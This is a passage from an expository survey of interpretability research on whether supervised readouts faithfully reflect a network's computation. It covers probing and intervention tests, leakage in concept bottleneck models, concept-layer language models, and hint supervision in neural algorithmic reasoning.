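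The input is the easiest thing to change. Kumar and colleagues altered the length of a sentence in their synthetic text and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. In the pencil problem, changing 12 to 13 should move the readout from 36 to 39 and the answer from 31 to 34. If the readout stays at 36, it doesn't track the computation. If both change, that is only weak evidence that the readout matches the computation, because a new input affects every way the model could reach the answer.

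A better version of this test changes an internal state at the point where the network first computes the product, but often nobody knows where that point is. An easier substitute is to examine the network's own mistakes. Suppose the readout shows 38 instead of 36, and the network then gives 33, the answer that follows from 38. If errors usually match in this way, the readout and the answer probably share a source or the network uses the state. It isn't enough that both tend to be wrong together, since a hard problem could cause two unrelated errors.

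### Three studies of networks without readout training

In 2026 three studies compared decodability with use in networks that nobody had trained on the readout in question.

Besides deleting and swapping states, Rodrigues and Kang fitted linear probes to them. The probes predicted whether a Sudoku digit broke the rule for its row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. For mazes, they predicted whether the path was valid with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level states and 92.1% from the low-level states. But the network finds a valid path about 92% of the time, so a probe that always answered "valid" would do about as well on mazes.

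Rodrigues and Kang then removed each probe's direction from the states. Performance barely changed on Sudoku or mazes, and removing random directions had a similar effect, whereas zeroing the high-level state throughout a Sudoku run lowered performance by 19.3 points. They conclude that the probe directions are not "causally privileged". This doesn't show that the network ignores the rules of Sudoku, because they describe a single projection, which may leave much of the information in place. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds of removal before linear probes could no longer find the starts of phrases in BERT.

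In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied Pythia language models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using eight checkpoints saved during the training of each. At every size, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.990) after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the change in the correct answer's score with the change from pushes in random directions.

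In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was no larger than the random pushes would explain. Four of the other five effects were in the wrong direction, all within the first 2,000 steps, and about two of 48 would cross the threshold by chance. The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal. The states were readable, but no model showed a significant effect on the answer at the end of training, so the delay remains a conjecture. The test could also have missed a small real effect in the two largest models, because their measurement noise was larger than the biggest effect found anywhere in the study.

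Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, because they could swap whole states as well as probe directions. They gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden conditions and emit a symbol at each step. A good predictor tracks the probability of each condition, and they call these probabilities its belief.

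One experiment used 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs pointed to different conditions. While Qwen-3-1.7B processed one sequence, its state at one layer and position was changed using information from the other. The intervention replaced the whole state, replaced only its main directions of variation, or made the smallest change that would make the probe show the other belief. The experiment measured how often the model's top prediction became the one that the other belief implied.

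All three edits generally steered the model. This is good evidence that a network can use a quantity that a linear probe finds, even when it wasn't trained to make that quantity readable. But on sequences that required a long memory, the probe already recovered the belief well in the first three layers, where even replacing the whole state failed to steer the model. A simpler statistic, the symbol that usually follows the current one, was also highly readable, but editing it had essentially no effect on those sequences. Editing it did steer predictions on sequences where the latest symbol was nearly enough to predict the next one. The same network could therefore use this statistic in only one of the two settings, even though it was readable in both.

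In a different model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief accurately, but no edit worked. The model also predicted the sequences less well than it could have, as one would expect if it encoded the belief without using it.

### What interventions can get wrong

An edit can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal operation, and a harmful effect from such an edit is poor evidence about how the model normally works. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's text quickly lost fluency when they fed it weighted averages of word embeddings, which it had never received in training, even without editing its hidden states. Unfamiliar states may also explain Xun's early results. In the largest model after 1,000 steps, the hidden state's component along the probe's direction was typically 0.038, while the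 standard push had length 1, about 26 times as large.

Khorasani and colleagues judge an intervention by whether it changes the intended property (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity, as used here). For example, changing a subject from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are" without altering anything else. They also warn that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may differ from the one the model uses. An edit can then change the probe's output without changing whether the model treats the subject as singular or plural. This is another possible reason for the null results of Xun and of Rodrigues and Kang.

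Backup routes can also hide a network's reliance on a state. In the Sudoku network, zeroing the low-level state at any one of the tested steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, but zeroing it at every step lowered accuracy by 19.3 points. The network could evidently make up for one missing state but not for all of them. A null result from a single edit is therefore weaker evidence against reliance than it seems, and experimenters should also edit several steps or copies together.

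Interchange interventions have another weakness when the experimenter has to search for the part of the state that holds a variable. A variable may be spread over many units, so a common method rotates the state until a few of the new coordinates behave like the variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the search may also bend and stretch the state, then under fairly mild assumptions some such mapping makes *any* algorithm a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that would produce it.

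They also found such mappings in practice. One task was to name the recipient in a sentence where one person hands something to another. With a flexible mapping, the proposed algorithm matched Pythia models almost perfectly even when the models were untrained and had random weights. In a smaller task, flexible mappings reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on an untrained network. The mapping itself had apparently learned the task, just as a large probe can learn the task it was supposed to detect.

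Restricting the search to rotations avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network stores information in a form that a rotation can recover. Supervised readouts have an advantage here because their training fixes in advance where the value should be and how to decode it, so the experimenter can test that mapping without searching for a better one. If the mapping fails and a flexible search then finds another that passes, that result does not show that the original readout is faithful.

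### Combining the tests

Use, bypass, leakage and shared source respond differently to two swaps and one upstream change. For the pencil problem, the first swap puts in the state from 4 × 10 − 7, whose readout is 40. The second puts in the state from a problem with the same readout as the original, such as 6 boxes of 6 pencils minus 9, where the product is again 36 but the answer is 27. If the readout shows everything in the state that the network uses, the second swap should change nothing.

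| How the network works | Answer after swapping in the state from 4 × 10 − 7 | Answer after swapping in the state from 6 × 6 − 9 | After changing the product to 40 upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the product in the state | 35 | 31 | Readout 40, answer 35 |
| Bypass | 31 | 31 | Readout 40, answer 31 |
| Leakage (the state also holds the final answer, and the network uses it) | 33 | 27 | Readout 40, answer 35 |
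| Shared source | 31 | 31 | Readout 40, answer 35 |

The swap between problems with equal readouts needs neither a probe direction nor a search. It also works when the readout is a whole language model, which has no simple set of directions to edit. Even if the state holds less direct information than in the table, such as the number of pencils given away instead of the finished answer, the swap would still change the answer when it should not.

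Before these tests, the readout should pass its controls on new problems, since there is no result to explain if it fails them. The swaps should use many pairs. If nobody can find the right internal state to change upstream, that test should use the network's own errors instead. Real networks will often match no single row exactly. A network that gives 35 on 60% of pairs and 31 on the rest relies on the state for some problems and not for others, so the share of pairs is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

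The hardest case to distinguish from a shared source is a network that normally uses the supervised state but switches to a copy when the two disagree. In both cases, the network answers 31 after a swap and 35 after an upstream change. Swapping the state and the copy together would reveal the copy's role, but the experimenter has to find the copy first.

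## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and computes its answer from those predictions alone. Because this supervised state is the only path from the input to the answer, developers don't have to test for a bypass around it. Leakage is still possible, and researchers disagree about whether developers should try to eliminate it.

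### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted ordinary image networks to this design. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. One part of the network, g, maps the image x to concept predictions ĉ, and a small second part, the head f, maps those predictions to the answer ŷ:

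ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests this on two tasks. The models graded the severity of arthritis in a set of 36,369 knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also identified 200 species of bird in a set of 11,788 photographs from 112 attributes.

Koh and colleagues contrast the concept bottleneck model with a network that predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the same image, where editing a concept cannot change the answer. The bottleneck makes the answer depend on the concept layer as a whole, but not necessarily on every unit in it. The head could leave the wing colour unit unused and get the wing colour from the beak shape unit, if that unit encodes both.

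There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels rather than g's predictions. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so it is the only method in which the task loss changes the concept units.

On birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for a standard network. Letting the task loss alter the concept units recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the units encoded more than their concepts. On x-rays, all three versions were about as accurate as the standard network.

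### Correcting a concept at test time

The main practical attraction of the design is that a person can correct it. If a model predicts a bone spur and a radiologist sees that it is only an image artefact, the radiologist can overwrite that value and rerun the head to get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by copying in the true labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

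Corrections are harder to make on the bird task because the units hold logits, unbounded scores that a formula converts into probabilities, so no particular score means "the wing is red". Koh and colleagues set a unit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data for "present" and to the 5th percentile for "absent". This also improved accuracy, although a large gain took several corrections.

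Replacing one model's concept predictions with the true values slightly increased its error. The model had been trained jointly on x-rays with λ = 0.01, a hundredth of the usual weight. Its head had evidently learned to use values that did not match the concepts' names.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control for checking whether corrections that help do so for the right reason. The experimenters raised the units for concepts present in each image, then repeated the test with the concept labels randomly reassigned to different units, keeping the number of edits per image the same. The benefit depended on the labels matching the units. This is good evidence that the head uses the concepts, but it does not show what else the head uses.

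### What soft values can carry

A concept is usually either present or absent, but a unit normally holds a soft value, meaning a probability or a logit. A person reads both 0.91 and 0.97 as "present", but the head can treat them differently. The leaking network in the three-bit example used this kind of difference between values that a person would read the same way.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with only one concept unit and compared each with an "oracle", a model that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. If the unit held only its concept, the bottleneck model should do no better than the oracle. The jointly trained model did better for all ten concepts. With the tenth concept, its typical error was 0.44 grades, compared with 0.80 for the oracle. Adding the other nine concepts reduced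 the joint model's error only to 0.42, so the single unit already held nearly all the information the model could use.

Independent training came much closer to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that it might be the only method that works as intended. They also drew saliency maps, which estimate which parts of an image influence a unit, and found that the "wing pattern" unit responded to the entire bird. This evidence is weaker, since they acknowledge that saliency methods may not suit these models. The labels could also explain the result, because the bird dataset gives every member of a species the same attributes and a network can therefore predict the wing pattern by recognising the species.

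Leakage also occurs without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze the network and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The true label for both concepts is "no" on every image, so a head given only those labels would be 50% accurate, but this head reached 69%.

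This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the two probabilities reveal roughly where an image lies among all the digits. Training did not reward the network for encoding whether a digit was odd, but the head used this information to predict it.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no properties, and Mahinpei and colleagues supervised units for only two of them. A model given the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the two units also carried information about the third property. Adding a spare unit did not reliably fix this, because that unit did not consistently encode the third property.

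One partial remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy was high with soft (unrounded) values and fell to about 50% with hard (rounded) ones, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even with hard values, a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about an image.

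*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In concepts-task leakage, a unit has more mutual information with the answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, a unit has more mutual information with another concept than the two concepts' true labels have with each other. The causes the paper identifies include an incomplete set of concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, and a head that cannot express the real relation between concepts and answer. For example, a linear head cannot compute the xor of two concepts, so training would favor storing the xor in one of the units.

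They illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the tumour-grade unit learns to also encode some information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly erase or change that information, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

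### Shuffling the concept labels

Developers can test a training method for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between training images and training the model again. A photograph of a truck might then receive the labels of a photograph of a frog. The labels keep their overall frequencies and their correlations with each other, but they no longer describe the images. If the answer depends on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance.

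Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, where chance is 1%. A hard bottleneck model and Park's own design, which both pass yes-or-no concepts to the head, each scored 1.0%. A label-free bottleneck model, which passes continuous values instead, scored 65.3%. This popular kind of model gets its concept labels from CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image. The label-free model had scored 64.8% with the correct labels, so making the names of its 892 concepts meaningless did not lower its accuracy.

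Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every concept from the shuffled label-free model, so nobody would use that exact model in practice. Its score shows how much a head can extract from hundreds of continuous units, whatever their names. The model with correct labels also seemed to depend on such information. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, setting 50 of the model's 143 concepts to their true values *reduced* accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. Part of the drop may come from the values chosen, since a continuous unit has no single correct value for "present".

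If a model trained on shuffled concept labels scores at chance, that is some evidence that the training method doesn't cause leakage, but it doesn't show that a particular model is free of it. The shuffled model is a different network from the one people will use, and training on real concept labels may allow leakage that training on shuffled labels does not.

### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. A unit is *sufficient* for a concept if it holds all the information about that concept, and *minimal* if it holds nothing else. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency, so a unit could even encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the concept could be recovered from the unit.

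They add a term that penalises everything else. If z is the unit for concept c, the new objective is

total loss = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × D(p(z | x), q(z | c))

with the last two terms summed over all concepts. Here p(z | x) is the distribution of the unit's value given the image, q(z | c) is a prediction of that value from the concept label alone, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If D is zero, then anyone who knows the label already knows everything the unit can reveal about the image.

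For a yes-or-no concept, the term amounts to a penalty on the squared distance between the unit's average value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. An ordinary concept loss would be fairly low for scores of 2 for one bird and 5 for another, since both clearly mean "present", but the new term pulls both toward 3. The target is also the value to write into the unit when a person corrects a concept.

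A squared penalty alone would be tiny for a very faint trace of other information, as the three-bit example showed. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit during training. Two values that differ by 0.01 are then almost impossible to tell apart. The best possible guess about which produced a given noisy value would be right about 50.2% of the time.

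To measure leakage, they left some relevant properties out of the concept labels. They then measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond the reduction from the true concept labels alone. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with minimal ones trained under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Answer accuracy, ordinary | Answer accuracy, minimal |
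|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary model predicted every concept correctly and gave the right answer 99.9% of the time. Two other designs that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the head scored 24.2%, so the named concepts were nearly useless for predicting the answer. The ordinary model got most of its accuracy from information outside those concepts, even though its concept predictions looked like an ideal explanation.

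On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little, probably in part because the models predicted only about 85% of the concept labels correctly. Their mistakes depend on the image, so they contain information about it that the true labels don't, and no penalty can remove this information unless the predictions improve. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on varied images. The penalty did little harm to the readout, since concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on the three photographic datasets.

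Corrections also worked better in minimal models. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Minimal models trained with a weak or moderate penalty generally gained the most from corrections, especially when the person corrected only some concepts. On AwA2, where there was little leakage, the choice of model made almost no difference.

### When the named concepts are incomplete

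*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a model limited to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Few people will choose a model that gives up so much accuracy to be easier to interpret.

The proposal allows "benign" leakage, which must meet two conditions. The leaked information must supply what the concepts lack for predicting the answer, and each concept must have its own identifiable part of the representation, which a correction can change without destroying the leaked information. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the model's answer after every concept is set to its true value. This trains the head to combine correct concepts with the other information it receives.

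The main experiment used the bird images but only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared a hybrid model, which had 22 concept units and 500 unsupervised units, with a non-leaky bottleneck model trained independently. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the bottleneck model 47.6%, and their concept accuracy was almost the same. The hybrid also responded well to corrections. Without the added loss, a large hybrid hardly responded to them at all, so having separate units for the extra information was not enough.

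This is convincing evidence that leakage and useful corrections are compatible, but it is less convincing about interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in each model's head for each species and found that 4.3 of the five were the same on average, about as many as for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. But 500 smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones. The unnamed units probably matter a lot, because the hybrid must have been right where the non-leaky model was wrong on at least a quarter of the test images.

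Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to conflate explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gives its answer. The 22 concepts cannot explain the species, but in a hard bottleneck, unlike in the hybrid, they fully determine the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

Whether leakage is acceptable therefore depends on what the readout is for. If people want an accurate model that they can correct, and its concepts leave out something the task needs, extra information is necessary and is best stored outside the concept units. If they need to know what a decision was based on, as the cancer doctor does, unnamed information defeats the purpose wherever it is stored. The two sides disagree less about design than their titles suggest, since Almudévar and colleagues also propose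 a separate variable for whatever the concepts miss, so that the concept units can encode only their own concepts.

### Language models with concept layers

No list of concepts can cover everything a language model needs to write ordinary text, so concept-layer language models usually include a side channel that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that a person cannot cleanly correct one concept if the side channel may also carry information about it.

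Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of model in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* and call them CB-LLMs. Their text classifiers have no side channel. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, a separate model scores how well each concept fits each text, and a linear head classifies the text from the concept units. These classifiers matched ordinary fine-tuned models, but one training step builds the answer into the concept labels by setting a concept's target to zero if it belongs to a class other than the text's own. A favourable restaurant review that complains about slow service would have a target of zero for "slow service" if that concept came from the list for unfavourable reviews.

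This step raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues present it as correcting mistaken concept scores, and it probably does correct many. But it also trains each unit's score to depend partly on the class, so a unit can match its target and still misdescribe the text. Their evaluation of faithfulness might not detect this, because they asked people to rate how well the units matched their concepts and to say which model's explanations were better. Such ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

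For generating text, CB-LLMs do have a side channel. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an unsupervised pathway next to the concept layer, with adversarial training to remove concept information. In such training, a second network learns to predict the concepts from the pathway, and the model learns to prevent those predictions from succeeding. If this works, it resolves Koh and colleagues' worry that the side channel might duplicate a concept, but it doesn't by itself limit how much the pathway contributes to the next word. The survey also mentions a penalty in such hybrid designs that encourages the model to rely on its concepts.

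The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues trained at the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, used it to label over a trillion tokens of text, and placed a concept module between the main network and the output layer. The model scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

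The module is additive, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and from a residual, the part that the concepts do not account for. This lets researchers calculate how much of a prediction came through each route, which is much harder in most networks. Madsen and colleagues report that as they increased training compute, more of the models' predictions came through concepts and less through the residual. They saw this both in diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens, and in models that generate one token at a time.

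That trend is encouraging, but a person relying on the readout needs to know how much the named concepts contributed to the particular prediction. Suppose they contribute 2 points to a token's score and the residual contributes 6. The named concepts are part of the computation, and suppressing them would lower the score as expected, but most of the support for that token comes from the unnamed residual. Even if the residual contributed nothing, the sum would show only how much each concept's representation contributed, and that representation could still encode information beyond the named concept.

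## Networks trained on the steps of an algorithm

A sorting algorithm passes through known intermediate states, so a developer can train a network on all of them and knows exactly what each reading should be. Neural algorithmic reasoning uses this approach. The network runs for a number of steps, and developers train it to predict both the correct output and the algorithm's state after each step, which researchers call a hint. If the network learns the algorithm's rule for getting from one state to the next, it should be able to apply that rule to inputs much longer than those in training.

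Sorting is a useful test case because all correct sorting algorithms produce the same output for a given list, so only the intermediate states can show which algorithm a network follows, if any.

### Hints for insertion sort

Insertion sort works from left to right. It takes the next item and moves it left past every larger item, so the items already covered stay in order. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 as an example. The first three items are already in order, so the algorithm inserts the 3 next. A pointer j marks where this insertion began, k follows the 3 as it moves, and i marks the item just to the left of k.

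| List before the comparison | Item at i | Item at k | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 > 3 | Swap the two items and move i and k left |
| 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 > 3 | Swap the two items and move i and k left |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 ≤ 3 | Stop, and move j to the 7 |

These three comparisons make up one run of the algorithm's inner loop.

Most work in this field uses the CLRS benchmark. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković et al., 2022) turns 30 textbook algorithms into training examples with hints. For insertion sort, the hints record which item comes before each item in the current order, which item the algorithm is inserting, and where it goes. They skip the inner loop because a network that connects every item to every other can find the right place in one step. Each step is therefore one whole insertion, so a list of 16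 items needs 15 steps.

The network holds a hidden state for each item. At every step, it passes messages between items and updates their states, and decoders read the next hints from those states. After the last step, a separate output decoder reads the sorted order. The total loss is the output loss plus the hint losses from all the steps.

At each step, the network receives its predicted hints from the previous step, along with the hidden states and the original list. It can therefore bypass the hints and get the information it needs from the other two inputs, even if the hints are wrong. Veličković and colleagues noted in 2022 that networks trained this way usually don't match the hints perfectly and deviate from the algorithm in subtle ways.

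### Sorted too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the benchmark's official network on insertion sort. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss barely fell. The network's accuracy on a representative hint was low throughout the 15 steps.

They then checked when the hidden states first contained the answer. After each intermediate step, they passed the states through the output decoder as if the run had ended there, and checked whether the result was a fully sorted list. This decoding did not affect the run.

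Of 64 lists, 5 already decoded as sorted after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of these lists at step 14, presumably because their last item was already in place, and the other 59 at step 15. After four steps, insertion sort has put only the first five items in order and has not processed the other eleven. A state that decodes to the full order at that point contains information that insertion sort would not yet have computed.

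This is not surprising given the architecture. The item that comes before 6 in sorted order is the largest item smaller than 6. When every item receives messages from all the others and can keep the largest suitable value, one round of messages is in principle enough to find it. Such a network does not need to insert items one at a time, and the output loss does not reward it for doing so.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour, but they caution that the network does not stop early and that early decoding does not reveal which sorting procedure it uses. The output decoder might do some of the sorting. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, found that the decoders of similar networks do a surprising amount of computation. But if the decoder did all the sorting, the number of sorted lists should be about the same after every step. The rise from 5 to 52 suggests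 that the main network does much of the sorting. The short training run is a bigger limitation. The loss curves cover only a tenth of the benchmark's usual 10,000 training steps, and a longer run might have fitted the hints better.

Training never satisfied the readout in this case. The readings were mostly wrong, so checking their accuracy is enough to reveal the mismatch, whereas revealing the bypass in the three-bit example takes an intervention. The study is good evidence that training can reduce the output loss with little change in the readout loss. It doesn't show how often a network satisfies a readout but computes its output another way.

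Losses at intermediate steps can also train a network to guess early if they require an answer before the network has had enough steps to compute it. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a recurrent transformer to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, and applied a loss on the final answer after every step. For points 12 links apart, the model cannot do better than about 50% by following links for only one step. It scored roughly 65–70% after one step, probably by using cues such as the total number of links, and it then failed on longer paths. Hints avoid this particular problem because they train the network to predict only what the algorithm has computed so far.

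### Earlier doubts about hints

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) found that hints often made results worse, although the benchmark's creators had considered them fundamental to progress. The paper compares three kinds of network, each trained on all 30 algorithms with and without hints and tested on larger inputs. Removing the hints raised the average score from 51.0 to 60.0 for one kind, from 52.3 to 57.0 for another and from 44.7 to 49.5 for the third. Each kind did better without hints on 16 to 22 of the 30 algorithms. Removing hints changes more than the loss, since the network also has no predicted hints to feed back into the next step.

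Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, observed that hints helped networks follow the algorithm's steps but had less effect on the final answer. They thought this was probably because networks receive the original input again at every step, which helps the answer more than the hints do.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) compared the predictions of insertion sort networks after every step with each network's final output, on lists of 64 items. The network trained without hints reached almost all of its final predictions in the first few steps. The predictions of the network trained with hints kept some of the algorithm's sequential order, but the network did not connect the intermediate order well with the output. They suggested that it may treat the hint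 sequence as a separate task from producing the answer.

That is closer to a true bypass than the 2026 result, because the hint-trained network did follow the hints to some extent. It also suggests that the rush to the output is not universal. The hints made little difference to test scores, which were 75.3% with them and 77.3% without. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's method used no hints and reached 98.7%, so their best sorter never had to learn the steps of insertion sort.

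Saldyt and Kambhampati found something similar for two other algorithms, breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. Average accuracy for breadth-first search was 94.8% with hints and 98.7% without them. For Bellman-Ford, it was 86.6% with hints and 90.1% without them. The averages with hints include some runs with slightly different settings. The hint-trained networks predicted the hints well only in the early steps. Across many trained networks, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network's internal steps matched the algorithm. They concluded that the hints are "not really used in the intended way".

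Whether a shortcut exists seems to matter a great deal. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) used the output decoder to read intermediate values from transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. In easier settings and on tasks without a shortcut, one kind of model consistently held the correct values at the right steps. Another kind often gave the correct final answer even though many of its intermediate values were hard to recover.

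Hints can improve a network's answers when training also controls what its hidden states depend on. Bevilacqua and colleagues used pairs of inputs for which the algorithm's next step is the same. For example, bubble sort begins with the same comparison on 2, 1, 3 and on 2, 1, 5, 3. They trained the network to represent that step the same way for both inputs, so that irrelevant items should not affect the representation. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, this method scored 92.7% on insertion sort, 17 points higher than ordinary training with hints.

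### When every hint is correct

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied networks that did satisfy their readout. The networks were trained on breadth-first search, which starts at one node of a graph and spreads outward by one link per step. The hint at each step is the set of nodes the search has reached so far. They trained 23 copies of a network on 6,000 small graphs, changing only the random seed. Almost all the graphs were at most five links deep.

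Six of the copies reproduced every hint on every training graph but failed on graphs that were both deep and densely connected. They were exact at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. One was exact until step 16 on a graph with 1,024 nodes, and by step 17 it had marked every node.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi worked out the final answer from the hints, so there was no bypass. The problem was in the hidden state that each network carried from step to step alongside the hints. When the researchers reset this state to zero every four steps and kept the hints, five of the six networks worked correctly.

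The readout showed only whether a node was reached, but the score behind it was continuous. This allowed a form of leakage in which the score for a node that the search had not come near rose step by step, while the readout still showed "not reached", until the score eventually crossed the threshold.

The trigger was each node's number of links, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. This number was higher in dense graphs than in nearly all the training graphs, and it pushed the score up faster. Fixing it at a typical value corrected all six networks without retraining. Retraining with 200 more dense graphs also prevented the failure. The original hints could not have distinguished these networks from correct ones, because they constrained the state for only a few steps and almost always on sparse graphs. The other 17 copies passed the same tests. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied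 only this algorithm.

### Removing the hidden route between steps

A hint usually contains everything the algorithm needs for its next step, so a network that follows the algorithm needs no other memory. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ForgetNet, which does not pass hidden states between steps. Each step receives only the original input and the hints predicted at the previous step.

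ForgetNet did better than the ordinary network on 23 of the 30 algorithms, including insertion sort, where it scored 24.6 points higher. It did worse on some others, where wrong hints early in training gave the later steps bad inputs to learn from. Each step passes information to the next only through the hints, but the hints can still leak extra information if the network passes them on as soft values.

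Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, closed this gap by forcing every state into a small, fixed set after each step. The network computes with ordinary vectors during a step, then picks one state for each node and discards the rest of the vector. A slightly higher score for a state affects later steps only if it changes which one the network picks. The network carries numbers such as link lengths separately and can use them only in restricted ways, such as choosing between neighbours.

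Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained these networks with hints for six graph problems, on graphs of at most 16 nodes. The networks then made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search at that size, an ordinary network got 98.5% of nodes right but no whole graph right. Without the step that forces states into the fixed set, their design did no better than ordinary networks.

A small set of states also allows a stronger check than any test on sample inputs. Each node receives exactly one message per step, and both the node and the message have only a few possible states, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could test every combination and confirm that the network moved to the right next state. This guarantees that the trained network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size.

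The architecture did not achieve this without the hints. None of the discrete networks trained on breadth-first search from inputs and outputs alone reached a perfect score, even on the validation data.

### A discrete insertion sorter

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort, this time including the inner loop. Each item is in one of six states: i, j, k, both j and k, next in line to become j, or none of these. The items form a chain, and values can move only between neighbours. The network also receives the result of each comparison between neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers.

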